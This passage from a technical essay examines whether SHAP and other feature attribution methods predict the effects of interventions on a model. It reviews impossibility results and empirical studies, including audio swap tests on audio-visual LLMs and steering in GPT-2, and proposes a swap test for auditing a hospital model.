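Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They picked 20 test inputs, moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it, and checked these predictions against the recorded outputs.

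SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, simpler methods that examine the model only near the input, such as taking its gradient, sometimes did much better. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method did about as well as guessing.

The first task failed partly because a high attribution was interpreted to mean that raising the feature raises the output. Even for the hospital's f = 2A + B, this interpretation is wrong for half of patients, because someone with A = −1 has a lab attribution of −2 although raising A raises the score. An analyst who divided the attribution by A's deviation from its average would recover the correct slope of 2. This objection doesn't apply to the second task, which used only the size of the attribution.

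The theorem is about the worst case. A single model is enough to ruin a rule's sensitivity or specificity, and Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that training may rarely produce such models. But they also examined very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, for suitable background data, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs for 25 to 50% of the models. An auditor therefore can't assume that attributions fail only on contrived models.

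The theorem also concerns only behaviour near one input, judged from the attributions at that input alone, whereas reliance in this audit covers any change of content at any input. Attributions at several inputs can reveal reliance that the attributions at one input miss. For f = x², the attribution is 0 at x = 1 and 0.21 at x = 1.1, and the difference equals the change in output. The average squared attribution is 2, so it correctly detects reliance here, as it does whenever the channels are independent.

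Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model repeatedly instead. Suppose its output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the analyst wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. With n random queries, their test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n.$$

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels under a watermark, a sensitivity above 90% is estimated to take about 20,000 queries. An auditor can avoid many of these queries by replacing the whole watermark as one channel, but this tests only the replacements the auditor tries.

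### When an irrelevant feature gets the larger score

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) judge attributions by a logical standard. They look for minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

In their example, a model has three yes-or-no features. It outputs x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0, and x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 are enough to guarantee it. The third feature is therefore irrelevant, yet it gets an attribution of 1/8 if absent features are equally likely to be 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the first feature gets an attribution of 0, although x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 form a minimal set that guarantees the output.

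Huang and Marques-Silva then searched Boolean functions of three and four features for worse cases. They present two classifiers with four features in which an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score while a relevant one gets zero, so the irrelevant one ranks higher.

A numerical model with two yes-or-no channels can have the same problem. Suppose it outputs 1 whenever the first channel is 1. If the first channel is 0, it outputs 4 when the second is 0 and 0 when the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first channel alone guarantees the output of 1. With absent channels again equally likely to be 0 or 1, the attributions are

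φ₁ = ½(1 − 1.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0

φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 1.5) + ½(1 − 1) = −½.

Direct changes give the opposite ranking. Flipping the first channel changes the output from 1 to 0, while flipping the second does nothing.

Whether these scores are wrong depends on what the value function should measure. In the three-feature example, x₃ gets credit because random filling sometimes sets x₁ to 0, and the model's output then depends on x₃. The model as a whole does rely on x₃, even if this prediction doesn't need it. Changing x₁ to 0 flips the output only because x₃ is 1, so x₃ is also relevant to this input, for example to someone who suspects that x₁ was entered incorrectly.

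An analyst who cares about guarantees can choose a value function that is 1 if the channels in S guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. Irrelevant channels then always get a score of zero and relevant ones a positive score. In the two-channel example, the attributions become 1 and 0.

Huang and Marques-Silva doubt that any such repair can be fast. For one class of Boolean circuits, deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm probably doesn't exist. Even with few channels, the auditor would have to prove that the output stays the same for every possible scan.

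They also found that the SHAP software, which approximates Shapley values, ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 113 of 3,200 inputs (3.5%) across six datasets.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of correlated features can't have three properties at once:

- Faithful: it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger attribution.
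- Stable: it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- Complete: it decides every pair, without ties.

The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that favours the first and another that favours the second. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features ahead of the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models, so it contradicts one of them. The argument uses nothing specific to Shapley values.

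Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. If a lender trains it 20 times with different random seeds, income may rank first in about half of the runs and the debt ratio in the rest. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when features are interchangeable.

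It is harder to predict how far the attributions diverge. For boosted trees, the theory gives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of the favoured feature and another feature whose correlation with it is ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, this ratio is 5.26, but the ratios measured from how often the trees used each feature were between 1.3 and 2.5. Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

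The hospital's auditor is auditing one installed model, so the ranking doesn't need to be stable across models. Ranking the channels by that model's own attributions therefore doesn't conflict with the theorem. If the hospital retrains the model and the ranking flips, both rankings may be right, because the two models may rely on different channels. An average over 25 models would describe the training procedure and could hide which channels the installed model relies on.

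Caraker and colleagues also conclude that SHAP-based audits for indirect discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated. The theorem doesn't imply this for a fixed lending model, but it does give the auditor a reason to repeat the audit after every retraining. "Faithful" also has a narrower meaning in the theorem than elsewhere in the audit, because a ranking counts as faithful if it matches the attributions, even if the attributions don't predict the effects of interventions.

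### A swap test for the hospital's model

To check that, the auditor can swap content between patients:

1. Draw pairs of patients at random, with each patient in only one pair, and keep them separate from the background data.
2. Compute the channel's attribution for both patients. The second patient's attribution minus the first's is the predicted change in output if the first patient receives the second's content.
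3. Copy the second patient's content for that channel into the first patient's record, leave everything else alone and run the model.
4. Compare the observed change with the prediction.

In the hospital example, replacing the lab value A₁ with A₂ changes the score by 2(A₂ − A₁). Replacing the site tag B₁ with B₂ changes it by B₂ − B₁, and replacing the note never changes it. The table gives the standard deviations of these changes and of the prediction errors.

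| Channel | Observed change | Error, marginal attributions | Error, conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab value | 2.83 | 0 | 1.13 |
| Site tag | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Note | 0 | 0 | 1.13 |

The marginal attributions predict every swap exactly. The conditional ones predict changes for a note that the model never reads.

The auditor should compare sizes as well as correlations. For the lab value, the conditional predictions have a high correlation with the observed changes, 0.94, despite the errors. The correlation can even be perfect when every prediction is wrong. If the model were A × B, replacing A with values from many other patients would lower the output by AB on average, but the attribution of A would be only AB/2, because the Shapley method splits the joint effect equally between the two channels.

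A low correlation can also be misleading. If the auditor compares each patient's attribution with the result of a single swap, the correlation is only 0.71 even when the attributions of the lab value are perfect, because the other patient's value adds noise. Comparing the swap result with the difference between the two patients' attributions avoids this.

The test is partly circular for marginal attributions, since they are averages of outputs on mixed records. If the model adds up separate effects of its channels, as f does, the predictions have to be right. Errors therefore point to interactions between channels or to mistakes in the program. The bug that swapped the labels of the lab value and the note would be obvious, because the program would predict large changes for the note and the auditor would observe none.

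A conformal interval is more useful here because the auditor can apply it to the prediction errors instead of the attributions. With 199 pairs and a 90% target, the auditor takes the 180th smallest absolute error. The observed change for a new pair then lies within that distance of its prediction with probability at least 90%. In the hospital example, this distance is 0 for the note's marginal attributions and about 1.86 for its conditional ones. The interval is now for an actual response of the model, so its width gives some evidence of how faithful the attributions are.

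### Swapped soundtracks

In *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) ran a swap test on nine language models that take video and sound. They chose 25 pairs of ten-second clips in which each clip had one clear sound event, such as a meowing cat paired with an ambulance siren. The models wrote a one-sentence caption for each clip with its original soundtrack and another for the same clip with its partner's soundtrack.

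If a caption for the cat video mentions a siren, the model has almost certainly used the sound. Audio-Visual Flamingo mentioned the event that was only in the soundtrack for 30 of 48 swapped clips, while the smaller version of video-SALMONN 2 Pro did so for 2 of 50. The low count doesn't prove that the smaller model ignores sound, since a new soundtrack could change other words in the caption.

Cascone and colleagues used the swaps to check their own attribution method, MALT, which divides each word's score (its logit) among the video, the audio, the prompt and the words already written, plus a remainder. For words about the heard event, MALT attributed more to the audio than to the video in all six models that produced enough such words to analyse.

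They also computed Shapley values for three models, with video and audio as the two channels. For these values, they replaced absent video with black frames and absent audio with silence instead of using the swaps, and they kept the caption the same. The table shows how well MALT's audio scores matched the effect of silencing only the audio, and how well they matched the Shapley values.

| Model | Same sign, sound silenced alone | Same sign, Shapley value | Correlation with Shapley value |
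|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 48% | 95% | 0.48 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | 91% | 97% | 0.62 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 44% | 31% | 0.08 |

The jump for Qwen2.5-Omni has the same cause as the failure of one-at-a-time masking for the OR model. For words naming the source of a sound, silencing the audio lowered its contribution by 0.66 on average, but the video's contribution rose by 0.69, offsetting the loss. The Shapley value also counts what the audio contributes when the video is absent.

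Matching signs are weak evidence, however, when nearly all the effects have the same sign. When Cascone and colleagues blacked out the video for Qwen2.5-Omni, the word's score fell in 94% of cases. Always guessing a fall would therefore have done as well as MALT, which had the right sign in 93%.

For MiniCPM-o, the blank inputs seem to be the problem. Replacing both channels raised the median score from 106.75 to 129.38, even though this removed the evidence for the words. The type of replacement also mattered for words naming the source of a sound, where silence raised the score by 1.20 on average and quiet white noise lowered it by 2.15.

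The study compares the swaps and the Shapley values with MALT, but not with each other, so it doesn't establish whether Shapley values predict the effect of a swap. The results for MiniCPM-o hint that they might not. MALT favoured the audio for 90% of the 20 words about heard events, as the swaps suggest it should, but MALT's audio scores usually had the opposite sign to the Shapley values. An auditor could test this directly by computing the Shapley values with other clips' soundtracks instead of silence.

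### SHAP scores and steering inside a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) intervened inside GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They trained probes on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then computed SHAP scores for the probes.

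The intervention, called steering, increases one feature at the last word of a review. Its effect is the resulting change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The effects of steering 116 features were compared with the features' average SHAP scores over 2,000 sentences. The comparison of importance uses only the sizes of the scores and effects, while the comparison of direction also uses their signs.

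| Probe | Rank correlation, importance | Rank correlation, direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |

Both correlations for importance were significant after a correction for multiple tests, but neither correlation for direction was. The result for importance is fragile, since no association remained significant after correction when the test used ten random draws of 20 features instead. On the neural network probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them predicts the effects of interventions.

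The SHAP scores explain a probe, but the steering test measures GPT-2's own output. A probe can use information that GPT-2 ignores, so the SHAP scores could describe the probe perfectly and still fail the test.

The averaging is an even bigger problem for direction. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight multiplied by how much higher its average activation is in the 2,000 test sentences than in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference and its sign are mostly due to chance. The probe's raw weights don't have this problem, and their correlation with the direction of steering was 0.410.

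Scores for single sentences avoid the problem of averaging too. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared these scores with the effect of switching off features that were active in the sentence. The correlations for direction were still only 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network, so averaging doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

They also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a phrase such as "it was wonderful", SHAP distinguished features whose activation had changed from those whose activation had not, with an AUROC of 0.792 (0.5 is chance). When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was at most 0.520. An auditor who checks attributions only by adding cues could therefore overestimate their accuracy.

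### How far agreement extends

If the attributions accurately predict the effects of swaps on fresh patients, the auditor can use them to predict the effects of similar swaps in the same population. For example, the hospital could estimate how much a wrong site tag would change a patient's score without running the model on every possible tag.

As with the OR model, predictions that are accurate for one kind of change may be wrong for another, such as changing two channels together, editing one corner of a scan or using a tag from far outside the old range. Agreement between the attributions and the interventions also doesn't show whether the site tag is a shortcut or a legitimate sign of local disease rates.

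### When the altered inputs are implausible

Swaps, like marginal removal, can produce records that no real patient would have. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that marginal attributions suit debugging when it makes sense to change the features independently. It also describes a compromise that computes these attributions using only realistic combinations of feature values.

The auditor can similarly swap notes only between patients with nearly the same lab value. The swapped notes then typically differ by 0.85 instead of 1.41, so the records stay plausible but the test covers less of the note's range.

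Matched swaps would almost never trigger the earlier rule that adds 10 to the score when the lab value and the note are far apart, but unrestricted swaps sometimes would. The auditor should report both results and examine the records that caused large changes.

Editing can also leave traces that the model may react to, such as a visible edge where the auditor has pasted a corner from one X-ray onto another. The auditor can test for this with a sham edit, which replaces one unmarked corner with another and should leave the output the same. Xie and Al-Moubayed used a control of this kind when they passed GPT-2's activations through the autoencoder without changing any feature and measured the effect of steering from that baseline.

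A sham edit can't show whether the model is reacting to a channel's content or to a combination of inputs that was absent from its training data. To tell these apart, the auditor needs real records with the unusual combination, such as notes that the hospital filed under the wrong patient.
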